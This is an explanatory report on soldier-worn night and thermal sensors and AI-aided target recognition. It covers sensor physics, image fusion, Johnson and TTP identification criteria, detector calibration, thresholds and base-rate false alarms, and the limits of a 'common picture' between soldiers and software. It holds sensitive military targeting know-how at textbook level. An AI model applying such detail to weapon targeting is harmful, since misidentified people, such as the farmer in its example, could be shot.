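# Human-machine teaming in soldier-worn systems: can soldiers and AI-assisted sensors share a common picture of the world?

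## What soldier-worn sensing systems do and what a common picture means

A soldier-worn sensing system is a set of cameras, a small computer, a display and a radio that an infantry soldier wears on the head and body. The cameras let the soldier see in the dark. The computer can overlay that view with map symbols, the positions of friendly troops and, in newer designs, marks on things that software has identified as possible threats. The radio can send those marks to other soldiers. Manufacturers present these systems as a step towards human-machine teaming, in which people and software divide a task and each adjusts to what the other does. Armies hope the systems will give a squad a common picture of what is going on around it. But "common picture" has at least three meanings, and a system can achieve one while failing at the others.

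### The parts of the system

The US Army is testing prototypes under its Soldier Borne Mission Command programme. The programme's predecessor was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that the Army no longer intends to test, produce or field, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

A prototype by the company Anduril has the usual parts. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) lists glasses, a sensor bar, a battery, a controller and an "edge compute device", a wearable computer that works without a distant server. The glasses serve as the head-mounted display, the screen or see-through optic that puts imagery and symbols before the wearer's eyes. Anduril says they weigh about 110 grams. The sensor bar holds the night cameras, and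 the wearer lowers it over the glasses after dark and stows it by day.

Night cameras are either low-light or thermal. Low-light cameras do the job of older image-intensification goggles, which amplify the little visible and near-infrared light present. Thermal cameras need no light because they record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit.

By day, the wearer looks through the glasses at the real scene, and the computer lays symbols over it, which is what augmented reality means here. With Anduril's next night design, the soldier will instead look at a camera image on small screens close to the eye. Quay Barnett, who runs the company's soldier systems, told DefenseScoop that the night view can carry the same symbols as the day view, across a field of view about 70% wider than that of current night vision. Soldiers have not yet tested that claim. Because everything the wearer sees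 in the night design comes through a camera and a computer, a fault in either one takes away the view itself along with the symbols.

Soldier-worn systems also include a radio and a power supply, which get less publicity. A Czech news article, Centrum.cz's *Měly vojákům promítat mapu přímo před oči*, describes the IVAS set as a helmet display with a computer on the chest, shaped batteries and an encrypted radio. The U.S. Army's *Army energizes wearable power systems research for improved Soldier tactical power* describes a single thin, flexible battery on the vest that powers radios, night-vision devices and weapons. Some armies spread the same functions over separate devices. Shephard's *Sensors for dismounts* (2024), for example, describes an American goggle that can show map graphics and friendly positions when a soldier pairs it with a Nett Warrior terminal.

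### Why armies want it

On 17 November 1965 two battalions of North Vietnamese infantry overran an American battalion in the Ia Drang valley and inflicted 276 casualties. Endsley, Holder and colleagues (2000) open their study for the Army, *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in the Infantry Operational Environment*, with this battle because they trace much of the defeat to a poor understanding of the situation. The Americans had moved in haste to avoid a bombing raid by their own side. They knew little about their mission, the terrain or where the enemy was. Their commander said afterwards that he doubted that anyone in the battalion could have described the situation.

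Infantry still fight at night and in smoke, where the unaided eye is nearly useless. To learn where their own side is, they look down at a map or tablet and lose sight of the ground in front of them. To warn others of a threat, they have to describe its location in words over a shared radio channel, and they may have only seconds. In promoting its product, Anduril says that squad leaders now piece together their view of a fight from maps, radios and improvised apps (summarised in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*). Elbit Systems of America, a competitor, similarly says that one display should spare soldiers from shifting their attention between separate devices (reported in Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*).

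Soldiers who tried an early IVAS headset in October 2020 gave some support to this. The U.S. Army's *Next-generation headset preps Soldiers for future battlefield* (2020) reports a platoon leader's account that he could see where his squads were and, without speaking, place a point on their displays to send them somewhere or warn them of an enemy. A Marine team leader liked having satellite positioning, communications and navigation in one device. The article is the Army's own publicity, and the men had spent a week learning the equipment, so it is better evidence of what users want than of what the headset achieved.

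Newer designs let soldiers see beyond their own line of sight. The former Elbit subsidiary now named Twenty-Six Defense says its users will be able to look behind a house using a drone's video and direct a squad based on what they see (quoted in Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*).

The case is reasonable, but Ia Drang also suggests its limits. A shared map might have shown the commander that his column had stretched out over 500 metres of trail. It would not have relieved the exhaustion of men who had been awake for 60 hours, or made up for the flank guards that the battalion neglected to post. The equipment also adds to a soldier's load. Ian Rose, an engineer at the British defence company QinetiQ, warned in Shephard's report against burdening soldiers with batteries and cables, and asked how a soldier would know that an adversary had not tampered with the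 data.

### One mark, from the sensor to the squad

In this invented example, a squad moves along the edge of a village an hour before dawn, with smoke drifting across from a burning field. The team leader in front wears the full set of equipment. Her thermal camera records a bright upright patch beside a wall two hundred metres ahead, where something is warmer than the stones behind it.

Her body-worn computer runs aided target recognition, software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor imagery and leaves the decision to a person. The software compares the patch with patterns learned from earlier images. It computes a score of 0.88 for "person" and 0.61 for "weapon" on the long thin object the figure is holding. Both scores clear the thresholds the engineers chose, so the software labels the figure "person, armed".

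A red bracket now appears around the patch, with the label beneath it. The bracket is a cue, a symbol that directs the wearer to something. The designers left out the scores to keep the view uncluttered, so she would see the same bracket for a score of 0.61 as for 0.99.

The radio then sends the rest of the squad a short message with a position, a label and a time. It does not send the thermal image, because video would fill the channel. A red symbol appears on every display, including those of two soldiers who cannot see the figure because a building stands between them and the wall.

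The team leader watches the figure bend, straighten, take a step and bend again. She remembers from the briefing that farmers here open the irrigation channels before sunrise, and judges that this is a man with a long-handled spade. She keeps her rifle down. But until she removes the mark or tells the others, the rest of the squad will still see an armed person marked beside that wall.

A false alarm occurs when the software marks something that is not a target, such as the farmer. It was right about "person" and wrong about "armed", so whether this counts as an error depends on which part of the label is scored. A miss occurs when the software fails to mark a target, for example if a second man lay in the ditch with a rifle, coated in cold mud, and no bracket appeared.

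The wearer can also make mistakes. In attentional tunnelling, the wearer focuses so closely on what the display marks that they miss unmarked events, as when the team leader studies the bracket and overlooks the man in the ditch. In automation bias, the wearer follows a machine's advice without adequately checking the evidence behind it, as when a soldier behind the building fires at the red symbol.

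Both worries are older than the current equipment. The US National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a review of an earlier Army plan for helmet displays, warned that a bright display directly in front of the eye could draw attention away from the surroundings. The reviewers doubted that any design could remove the danger completely. They also cited research in which people who worked with automation were worse at noticing its errors and taking over when it failed than people who had done the whole task by hand. That research concerned system operators in general, so it is a reason to test infantry displays but does not show how large the effect on a patrol would be.

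Advocates tend to describe these systems working well. *The Virtual Sixth Sense*, an essay by Padgett that promotes them, describes a squad leader whose display shows a 97% facial match between a man in a village house and a wanted scientist. After a voice comparison, the software assistant reports that the identification is conclusive. Padgett makes clear that the scenario is fiction, so it cannot show whether matches displayed at 97% would be right 97 times in 100.

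### Situational awareness

The team leader had situational awareness, which the label lacked. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, gave the usual definition in a 1995 theory paper: perceiving the elements around one in a given space and time, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) stress in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* that each level builds on the one below, so an error in perception can also spoil comprehension and projection.

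For a dismounted soldier, perception (Level 1) is noticing the warm figure by the wall and the long object in its hands. Comprehension (Level 2) is recognising a farmer at work who poses no threat. Projection (Level 3) is expecting him to follow the channel to the gate, where he will meet the squad in two or three minutes and may be frightened. The software in the example contributed to Level 1 and produced a guess about one element of Level 2.

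The elements go well beyond positions. Holmquist and Goldberg, in *Dynamic Situations*, include telling combatants from civilians and allies, and knowing the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a soldier may use force. The National Research Council also distinguished local awareness, of the soldier's immediate surroundings, from global awareness, of where the wider force is and what headquarters wants. Because attention is limited, improving one can reduce the other. A helmet display could plausibly improve a soldier's understanding of the wider battle while making him easier to surprise.

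Endsley's definition treats awareness as something a person knows at a given moment, so it can be tested. An experimenter can stop an exercise, ask a soldier where the enemy is and what the enemy will do next, and compare the answers with what the instructor running the exercise knows. *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* asks whether it is enough, or even necessary, for each member to be aware independently, and treats a team's awareness as something that emerges as its members interact. On that view, quizzing soldiers one at a time could miss the interactions that matter, such as the team leader radioing about the spade.

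### Three meanings of "common picture"

In its plainest sense, a common picture means that every display shows the same data. The military calls this a common operational picture, one display of positions and events given to many users. In the invented case, the squad has this as soon as the red symbol appears on every display. Engineers can check it without asking anyone's opinion, by recording whether each message arrived, how late it was and how far the symbol lay from the true position. Colonel Phil Kiniery, who directed the Army's work on soldier equipment, told Shephard that digital devices reduce misinterpretation because they pass on "factual data". That is true of a position from a satellite receiver, but "Person, armed" is already an interpretation, and the network transmits it just as quickly and accurately.

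A common picture can also mean that the soldiers understand the situation in the same way. This shared awareness is the overlap in team members' understanding of the parts of the situation they all need to know about. A medic and a machine gunner, for example, have no reason to know all the same things. Saner and colleagues use a made-up case with seven true facts to show how agreement can mislead. One person reports five of the facts and adds two falsehoods, while another reports four and adds one. They agree on four items, one of which is false. Earlier researchers had labelled such a case "inaccurate but shared". Saner and colleagues do not count it as shared awareness, and that seems the right rule for a squad with a false red symbol on every display.

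People given identical data may not reach this kind of understanding, partly because their experience differs. *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, by Strater, Endsley and colleagues, reports that in simulated urban exercises for platoon leaders, experienced officers attended more to the enemy's locations and strengths, while less experienced officers attended more to the strengths of their own side. The researchers thought the result needed further study.

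Saner and colleagues measured shared awareness among 17 trainees during a simulated rescue operation. They expected it to be best among those closest to the organisational hub, but it was better further from the hub. The group was small and worked at desks, so the result may not carry over to a patrol. Still, it counts against assuming that more links bring more common understanding.

There is less evidence about situational awareness than about data because it is harder to measure. Around 2000, CNA, an American research organisation, saw no generally accepted, objective way to measure it in individuals or groups. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) was still proposing a common definition for military testers, and predicted that automation and AI would make measurement more difficult.

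In its most ambitious sense, a common picture is an understanding that soldier and machine share. Companies are working towards something like this. In Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026), Dave Marra, chief executive of the prototype maker Rivet, imagines a soldier telling a drone in ordinary speech to circle over a hill, look at a target there and send back video. Soldier and drone would at least have to identify the same hill and the same target. It is unclear whether they would have to share more than that. The evidence is weakest here because the established test compares two people's answers to the same question. Software like the detector in the example can return a label and a score, but it cannot explain why a man would be standing by a wall at that hour. A large language model might produce a fluent explanation, and Barnett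 told DefenseScoop that Anduril sees considerable promise in frontier models worn on the body. How much a fluent explanation would prove depends on what information soldier and machine can each have about the other, which researchers discuss as common ground and transparency.

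## How night, thermal and spectral sensors make an image

A soldier and software can share only what a sensor has recorded, and every night sensor misses part of what the eye would see by day. In the invented example, the thermal camera detected the farmer by his body heat. An image intensifier would have relied on starlight reflected from his clothes, so the smoke might well have hidden him.

The eye responds to light with wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), an Army report on predicting what observers can make out through a sensor, divides imagers into two kinds. Reflected-light imagers work between 0.4 and 2 micrometres and need some light from the sun, moon, stars or lamps. Thermal imagers record the radiation that objects themselves emit, at 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres,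 two bands that pass well through air.

### Image intensification

An intensifier tube turns faint light into electrons, multiplies them and turns them back into light. A lens focuses the scene on a photocathode, a thin layer that releases electrons when light strikes it. The electrons enter a microchannel plate, a disc with millions of microscopic channels, where a high voltage drives them into the walls and each one knocks more loose. The multiplied electrons hit a phosphor screen, which glows where they land, and the soldier views the glow through an eyepiece. A diagram in L3Harris' *A New Generation of Night Vision Technology* labels most of these parts.

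The photocathode also responds to near-infrared light, just beyond the visible range, which helps because the night sky supplies more of it than visible light. It also detects near-infrared aiming lasers, which the naked eye cannot see. The image looks familiar because it consists of reflected light and shadow. A soldier can recognise a face at close range or look through a window. The image is monochrome because the electrons carry no information about the wavelength of the light that released them, and the phosphor glows in one colour, green in older tubes and white in newer ones.

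Amplification cannot make up for a lack of light, because photons arrive at random and the random variation grows with the square root of their number. If light from a patch of the scene releases 10,000 electrons from the photocathode, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, but if it releases 100, the variation is about 10, or 10%. The tube multiplies this noise along with the signal, so on a dark night the picture turns grainy and low-contrast details disappear first. Smoke, fog and dust also degrade the picture.

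### Thermal imaging

By Wien's law, the wavelength in micrometres at which an ideal emitter radiates most strongly is 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvin. Treated as ideal emitters, skin at about 305 K (32 °C) peaks near 9.5 micrometres and a stone wall at 283 K (10 °C) near 10.2. These peaks are so close that a thermal camera distinguishes the person from the wall by how much radiation each emits, since a warmer surface emits more at every wavelength.

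Each pixel in a soldier-worn thermal camera is usually a microbolometer, a tiny plate that warms slightly as it absorbs radiation. Warming changes the plate's electrical resistance, which the electronics convert into a number, and a display shows that number as a shade of grey. Other thermal cameras use a chilled detector, which can be more sensitive, but the cooler adds weight and draws power. In *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues used one camera of each type to film people on a grassy field in Maryland in late July.

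The differences they measured were small. In the long-wave camera, a person differed from the background by 2.4 °C by day and 3.7 °C at night. Clothing explains much of this, because the camera records the outside of a jacket and only the bare parts of the body at skin temperature. Their formula for the difference also counts unevenness within the person:

difference = √[(average temperature of person − average temperature of background)² + (spread of temperatures across the person)²]

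As the ground warms towards the temperature of the clothes, the first term shrinks to zero. Only the second remains, so the image shows a warm face and a cool sleeve with parts of the outline missing between them. Engineers call this thermal crossover. Outdoors it tends to happen twice a day, after sunrise and after sunset, because soil, stone and people heat and cool at different rates. Turning up the gain helps only up to a point. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of a tank whose wheels and engine glow after a drive. Once the tank has cooled, the observer has to raise the gain to see it, and the detector's noise rises with it until the tank is lost in the noise.

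Thermal imaging works through much smoke and fog, but it does not show paint, print or the colour of a uniform unless they affect temperature. A face becomes a pattern of warm and cool areas that even a friend might not recognise. Ordinary window glass blocks long-wave infrared, so the camera shows the temperature of the pane, and perhaps a reflection of the soldier's own warmth, but not a man standing behind it. Shadows, which help the eye judge depth and shape, mostly disappear. Untrained observers find such images very hard to interpret, according to Vollmerhausen and Jacobs.

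### Short-wave infrared and spectral imaging

Short-wave infrared, from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 micrometres, is reflected light that the usual intensifier tube cannot detect. A camera for this band needs a different detector material, commonly indium gallium arsenide, whose pixels convert light into electric charge that a processor turns into a grey image. The image keeps much of the natural shading of a face, and the camera works through window glass. It can also show some laser rangefinders and designators that a thermal camera misses. It does not record true colour, and it produces no picture if there is no light to reflect. Boettcher and colleagues had to use a prototype camera for this band in their 2010 study. The goggles that the US Army has since bought in quantity combine intensifier tubes with a long-wave thermal sensor and have no short-wave channel.

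Multispectral cameras record a handful of separate wavelength bands, while hyperspectral cameras record dozens or hundreds of narrow, adjacent ones. Each hyperspectral pixel therefore holds a spectrum, a curve of brightness against wavelength. A camouflage net and a bush may look equally green, but living leaves reflect strongly just beyond 0.7 micrometres and some green dyes do not. Software can compare the curves and colour the net red. The wearer would then see the result of a calculation, because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor and no screen can show it 200 separate bands.

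Splitting the light into 200 bands leaves each with about 1/200 of it, and by the square-root rule the signal-to-noise ratio in each falls about fourteenfold. A modest 640-by-512-pixel camera recording 200 bands at 12 bits and 30 frames a second would also produce about 24 gigabits of data a second. Many instruments avoid this by scanning the scene line by line, which works on an aircraft or a tripod but not on a running soldier's head. Hyperspectral imagers therefore remain too large or too slow for infantry to wear routinely.

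### Fusing two images into one

Infantry already wear fused goggles, which combine two bands. The US Army's Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular (ENVG-B) has two white-phosphor intensifier tubes and a long-wave thermal sensor in a helmet device that weighs 2.5 pounds, or 1.1 kg (PEO 360 Portfolio, *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle*, an Army programme page). L3Harris, the manufacturer, reports in *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular (ENVG-B)* (2024) that it has delivered more than 10,000. Lafontaine (2025) reports in *C5ISR Center researchers deliver improved night-vision tech for air crews* that Army engineers worked with industry to adapt the design for aircrews as the Binocular Night Vision Device-Fused (BNVD-F).

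Fusion starts with aligning the two sensors' images. Because the sensors have separate lenses, their images can coincide exactly at only one distance. If the lenses are 3 cm apart and the maker has aligned the images for distant objects, the mismatch for a man 100 metres away is 0.02 degrees, which is too small to notice. At two metres it is nearly a degree, and his thermal image is visibly shifted to one side of his body.

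The next step is weighting, which means choosing how much each image contributes. A digital system can then combine them pixel by pixel:

fused brightness = w × thermal brightness + (1 − w) × intensified brightness

With w at 0.3, a pixel that is bright in thermal (200 out of 255) and dark in the intensified image (40) comes out at 88, so a warm man in a black doorway becomes visible. Some goggles instead combine the images optically, by laying light from a small thermal display over the phosphor image. The amount of thermal image added can also vary. L3Harris' *BNVD-Fused* (2025) shows an overlay in which hot things appear white and an outline mode that draws only their edges, leaving the intensified detail inside uncovered.

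The last step is to add colour, which can show the wearer which parts of the picture came from heat. The War Zone's *The View Through The Army's New Night Vision Goggles Looks Straight Out* describes a reddish tint in places in footage the Army released of the view through an ENVG-B. The red represents temperature, not the object's colour.

The best evidence for how fusion affects a soldier's performance dates from 2004, when the Army tried a fused prototype on 72 soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, and compared it with a goggle that only intensifies light. *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle Customer Test* (Carstens, Bonnett and Redden, 2006) reports the results. On a street between two rows of buildings, soldiers looked for live people, heated targets and unheated targets.

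| Targets found | Intensifier only | Fused prototype |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9% | 93.6% |
| Heated targets | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| Unheated targets | 79.5% | 66.9% |

Soldiers also found people faster with the fused goggle, averaging 9.6 seconds compared with 16.4. But they did worse on the cold targets. The researchers thought this was because hot spots drew attention away from things visible only in the intensified image. Soldiers would presumably have the same trouble finding anything at the temperature of its surroundings, such as a tripwire or a rifle left on a windowsill.

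In a mock attack under smoke, defenders' longest kills averaged 49 metres with the fused goggle and 26 metres with the older one. They hit about the same share of attackers with each, 68% with the fused goggle and 70% with the older one. The fused goggle was a prototype whose thermal channel kept cutting out, so these figures may understate what the technology can do. They are also not measurements of today's ENVG-B.

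### Looking through an optic and looking at a screen

A soldier using an intensifier tube sees the scene indirectly, as a glow on a phosphor screen. The glow follows the scene almost instantly and needs no computer. A digital night-vision system reconstructs the scene: a camera divides it into pixels and frames, a processor alters them, and a screen displays the result. This makes it possible to add symbols freely or send the picture to someone else, but it also causes delay.

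If capturing, processing and drawing an image take three frames at 60 frames a second, the display lags by 50 milliseconds. A soldier who sweeps their head at 100 degrees a second will turn five degrees in that time. On a fully digital display, the whole view lags together, which can make wearers feel sick. In an optically fused goggle, only the thermal layer lags, so the thermal glow would trail five degrees behind a man who, at 100 metres, is about a third of a degree wide. Soldiers at Fort Benning complained of such a lag while scanning and called it a "ghost effect".

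Night-vision goggles also limit the field of view. Two unaided eyes cover nearly 200 degrees horizontally, while the ENVG-B covers 40. In *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle (ENVG)*, the manufacturer L3Harris lists a panoramic night-vision goggle that covers 97 degrees. The thermal and intensified layers of a fused image may also cover different areas. In the 2004 prototype, the thermal image filled a rectangle of 19 by 14 degrees in the middle of a 40-degree circle, so a man near the edge had no thermal glow. When the thermal camera lost power and restarted, its start-up screen covered the intensified image in the centre of the view.

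The fused goggle was also worse for close work because it did not focus close enough. Only 32% of soldiers could read a grid reference off a map through it, compared with 76% through the older device. Soldiers preferred the older device for judging depth too, although both devices had a single eyepiece, which removes the depth cue of seeing with two eyes. The ENVG-B's two tubes can restore some of that cue.

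### Detecting a person and identifying one

A sensor that is good enough to find a warm shape may still fall far short of showing who or what it is. If a thermal sensor has 768 pixels across an 8-degree field, each pixel covers about 0.01 degrees, or a square 9 cm on a side at 500 metres. A person 1.8 metres tall is then about 20 pixels high. A rifle 5 cm thick fills about half a pixel, so the pixel's value is an average of the rifle and whatever is behind it. If the rifle is 2 °C cooler than the coat behind it, the pixel reads only about 1 °C cooler, and the rifle appears at best as a faint streak. Eight degrees is a narrow view, more like a weapon sight's than a goggle's. If the same 768 pixels covered 40 degrees, the person would be about four pixels high.

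For decades engineers estimated such limits with the Johnson criteria. In work published in 1958, John Johnson used image intensifiers to view scale models of military vehicles alongside charts of black and white bars. For each viewing task, he worked out how many pairs of the finest visible bars, or cycles, would fit across a vehicle when observers had an even chance of success. A later version of his table, reproduced by Leachtenauer, gives 1.0 cycle across the vehicle's smallest dimension to detect it, 4.0 to recognise its type (such as tank or truck) and 6.4 to identify the model. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so detection needs at least two pixels across that dimension and identification needs about 13.

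These numbers describe vehicles. For people, what they are holding often matters more, and *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012) made a first attempt at a standard for identifying it. Adomeit recorded a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest and asked 17 observers to name them. His preliminary values, measured over a width of 24 cm, are 2.5 cycles to see that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell the class of weapon or recognise civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object.

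The example sensor fits 1.3 cycles into 24 cm at 500 metres. It would reach 2.5 cycles at about 265 metres, 3.5 at about 190 and 5 at about 130. These are maximum distances, because the calculation ignores blur and noise. If the team leader had been using this sensor when she saw the farmer at 200 metres, she would have had 3.3 cycles, enough to see that he was holding something but slightly too few to tell a weapon from a tool. Software labelling the same image would have no more detail to work with.

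Vollmerhausen and Jacobs consider the Johnson criteria fundamentally flawed because they judge a sensor only by the finest detail it can show. Two sensors can share that limit while one gives much better contrast in the coarser shapes, and Johnson's rule would rate them equal. Their replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, adds up the visible contrast at every level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

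Here ξ is the fineness of the detail, C is the target's contrast at the sensor, and CTF(ξ) is the threshold, the lowest contrast an observer can see through the device at that fineness. The sum runs over every fineness at which C exceeds the threshold. Johnson's rule in effect counts each of these as 1, while the TTP metric counts contrast at four times the threshold as 2.

Multiplying the TTP value by the target's size and dividing by its distance gives V, the amount of detail resolved on the target. The chance of success depends on how V compares with V50, the amount at which observers succeed half the time once the researchers have corrected for lucky guesses:

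P = (V/V50)^E / [1 + (V/V50)^E], where E = 1.51 + 0.24 × (V/V50)

If an observer has a 50% chance of success at some distance, halving the distance raises that chance to about 80% and doubling the distance cuts it to about 24%, leaving aside contrast lost in the air.

Researchers have to measure V50 in experiments, and its value depends on what else the target might be. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say nobody can answer the question "At what range can I identify a T-72 tank?" as it stands. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had T-72s, and Egypt, an American ally, owned both American M60s and Soviet-built T-62s. A T-72 looks much like a T-62 and little like an M60, so the answer depended on which tanks the Egyptians had brought. Likewise, at a given distance, it is harder to tell the farmer from a man with a rifle than from a cow.

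Boettcher and colleagues measured V50 for people, using actors in nine roles, including a US soldier, an insurgent with a rocket launcher, a labourer with a shovel and a reporter with a microphone boom. The researchers trained observers, most of them serving military personnel, on these roles. The observers then watched blurred ten-second clips and chose among the nine. V50 was 11 to 13 in reflected light (visible, intensified and short-wave) and 16 to 24 in thermal, where a higher number means observers needed more detail. A second way of calculating contrast narrowed the gap at night but did not close it. Thermal imaging, which makes people easiest to find in the dark, therefore makes them harder to identify. The instructors at Fort Benning had taught soldiers to find people with the thermal image, then turn it down and identify them in the sharper intensified image.

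The researchers repeated the test with still images, and V50 rose to between 42 and 63, which means observers needed roughly two to five times as much detail as when they watched the person walk. Some of the difference may arise because the clips showed every side of the actor, while each still showed only one. But the result also fits with the team leader recognising the farmer by watching him move.

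## How software finds and labels a possible target

The aided target recognition software on the team leader's body computer receives the same thermal image that she sees, as a grid of numbers. Most such software processes one frame at a time, so it cannot use the movement that helped her recognise the farmer. From each frame it computes where people may be, what they may be holding and whether to draw a bracket.

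### From image to bracket

Most current designs use a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. A training program compares the network's boxes and labels with the human ones, then adjusts the multipliers, called weights, to reduce the difference. The weights stay fixed while soldiers use the system on patrol.

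The computer first resizes each frame to suit the network, commonly to 640 by 640 pixels. With the 768-pixel, 8-degree sensor described earlier, the farmer at 200 metres would be about 49 pixels high in the original frame and 41 after resizing.

The network then picks out candidate regions. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. A two-stage detector finds regions that might contain something, then runs a classifier on each. A one-stage detector computes boxes and labels in a single pass, which is faster and suits live video. The best-known one-stage family is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". A detector may draw several overlapping boxes around one man, so many programs keep the box with the highest score and delete those that overlap it heavily. This step can also delete the box around a second man standing close behind the first.

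For each box, the network produces a raw value r for each class of object, and a formula commonly squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

In the invented example, a raw value of 2.0 would give the score of 0.88 for "person", and a raw value of 0.45 would give the 0.61 for "weapon". The formula does not take into account how often earlier marks with the same score were right. The software discards anything that scores below a threshold.

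A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame. It uses a man's last few positions to predict where he should appear next, allows for the turn of the wearer's head, and adds the best-matching box to his track. A track is the running record of one object's identity, position and movement. Tracking can keep a label from changing when a frame is blurred, but if two men cross behind a wall, the tracker may attach the label "armed" to the wrong one.

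Finally, the software converts the box's position in the image into a direction and draws the bracket there. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, writing in DSIAC Journal (2020), warned that such highlights could switch rapidly between threat and non-threat, so the wearer would know that something is there but not what it is. They also noted that the correct label can change, since a man may hide a weapon or take one out. A tracker that averages labels over many frames reduces the flicker but responds late to real changes, such as when the man picks up a rifle.

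### Why 0.9 need not mean nine times in ten

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often its marks are correct. For example, about 80% of marks with a score of 0.8 should be correct, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). The detector is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

To measure the mismatch, testers sort marks into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were right:

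calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all marks in the group) × |average score − share right|

Suppose a test produces 100 detections scored around 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 scored around 0.6, of which 50 are correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. This calculation leaves out people the detector misses, because they get no score. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the people in view.

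Detectors are often poorly calibrated. *Beyond Classification* (2023), which tested detectors on three popular datasets, called modern ones "intrinsically miscalibrated". One likely reason is that training keeps pushing scores towards 1 on examples the network already labels correctly. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also notes that a detector's precision, the share of its marks that are right, may vary across the image. A score of 0.9 might therefore be less reliable near the edge of the view than in the centre.

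Engineers can correct scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw value by a constant, chosen so that the scores match how often the software is right on a set of labelled images. With a constant of 2, a raw value of 2.2 gives a score of 0.75 instead of 0.90. The correction depends on those images resembling what the camera will record later. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that the usual methods fall short in new settings without labelled images, which would include most places a squad is sent.

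The effect can be large even in simple tasks. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that one measure of calibration error for a digit-reading network rose from 0.39 on the kinds of image it had learned from to 3.14 on a different collection. The network classified whole images and did not have to find anything in them, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be for a thermal detector.

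### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes what a threshold can and cannot do. It uses two rates:

hit rate = armed people marked ÷ all armed people

false-alarm rate = unarmed people marked ÷ all unarmed people

On a plot of the detector's raw "weapon" values for everyone it processes, unarmed people form one bell-shaped heap and armed people form another further to the right. The heaps overlap because some spades look like rifles and some rifles are barely visible. The threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, is a vertical line through both heaps, and the software marks everyone to the right of it. Moving the line to the right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving it to the left does the opposite.

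Only a better sensor or a better network can move the heaps apart. If they have the same bell shape and width, the distance between them is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. If engineers raise its threshold until the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5%, the hit rate falls to about 64%. To keep the 90% hit rate as well, they would need a detector with a d′ of about 3.9.

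The best place for the line depends on how common armed people are and on how bad each error is. If correct answers cost nothing, the software should mark someone only when

(how likely this image is from an armed person ÷ how likely it is from an unarmed one) > (unarmed people ÷ armed people) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one person in 100 is armed and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the image must be 99 times as likely if the person is armed as if they are unarmed to justify the label "armed". If a miss is 99 times as bad, any image that favours "armed" is enough. A false alarm does little harm when a bracket only prompts a second look, although repeated false alarms may change how the wearer treats the next bracket. It does far more harm if soldiers take the bracket as grounds to fire. The right threshold therefore depends on how the squad will use the bracket, which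 the engineers may not know when they set the threshold.

Engineers can choose the threshold by trying many settings on test images. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) varies the threshold from 0 to 1 on four detectors and records how performance and calibration change. A threshold chosen this way suits the test images, including their mix of armed and unarmed people.

### When few people are armed

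Suppose a squad's cameras record 1,000 people, 10 of whom are armed. Software with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate marks nine of the 10 as armed, but it also marks about 50 of the 990 unarmed people. Although both rates seem good, only nine of the roughly 59 marks, or about 15%, are right.

| Detector | Armed people marked | Unarmed people marked | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
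| 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| Same detector with a higher threshold: 64% hits, 0.5% false alarms | about 6 | about 5 | about 56% |
| Better detector: 90% hits, 0.5% false alarms | 9 | about 5 | about 65% |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-alarm rate, because unarmed people far outnumber armed ones. About a third of the better detector's marks are still wrong.

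The same arithmetic affects calibrated scores. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half of the people are armed, so that a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Because the two groups are the same size, an armed person is nine times as likely as an unarmed one to get that score. In a village where one person in 100 is armed, the odds that a person with that score is armed are 9 to 99, so the score is right about once in twelve. This assumes that each group looks the same in the village as in the calibration images.

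These figures also count each person once, whereas a camera records a man walking past in hundreds of frames. Errors in those frames are not independent. The farmer's spade is still a long thin object in the next frame, so a network that mislabels it once will probably do so again. If errors were independent, with a 5% chance in every frame, the software would falsely mark an unarmed man at least once in ten frames about 40% of the time. Requiring agreement in four frames out of five would then cut false alarms to 0.003% and raise hits slightly, to 92%. Because errors tend to repeat, the real improvement would be smaller.

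### Outside the training data

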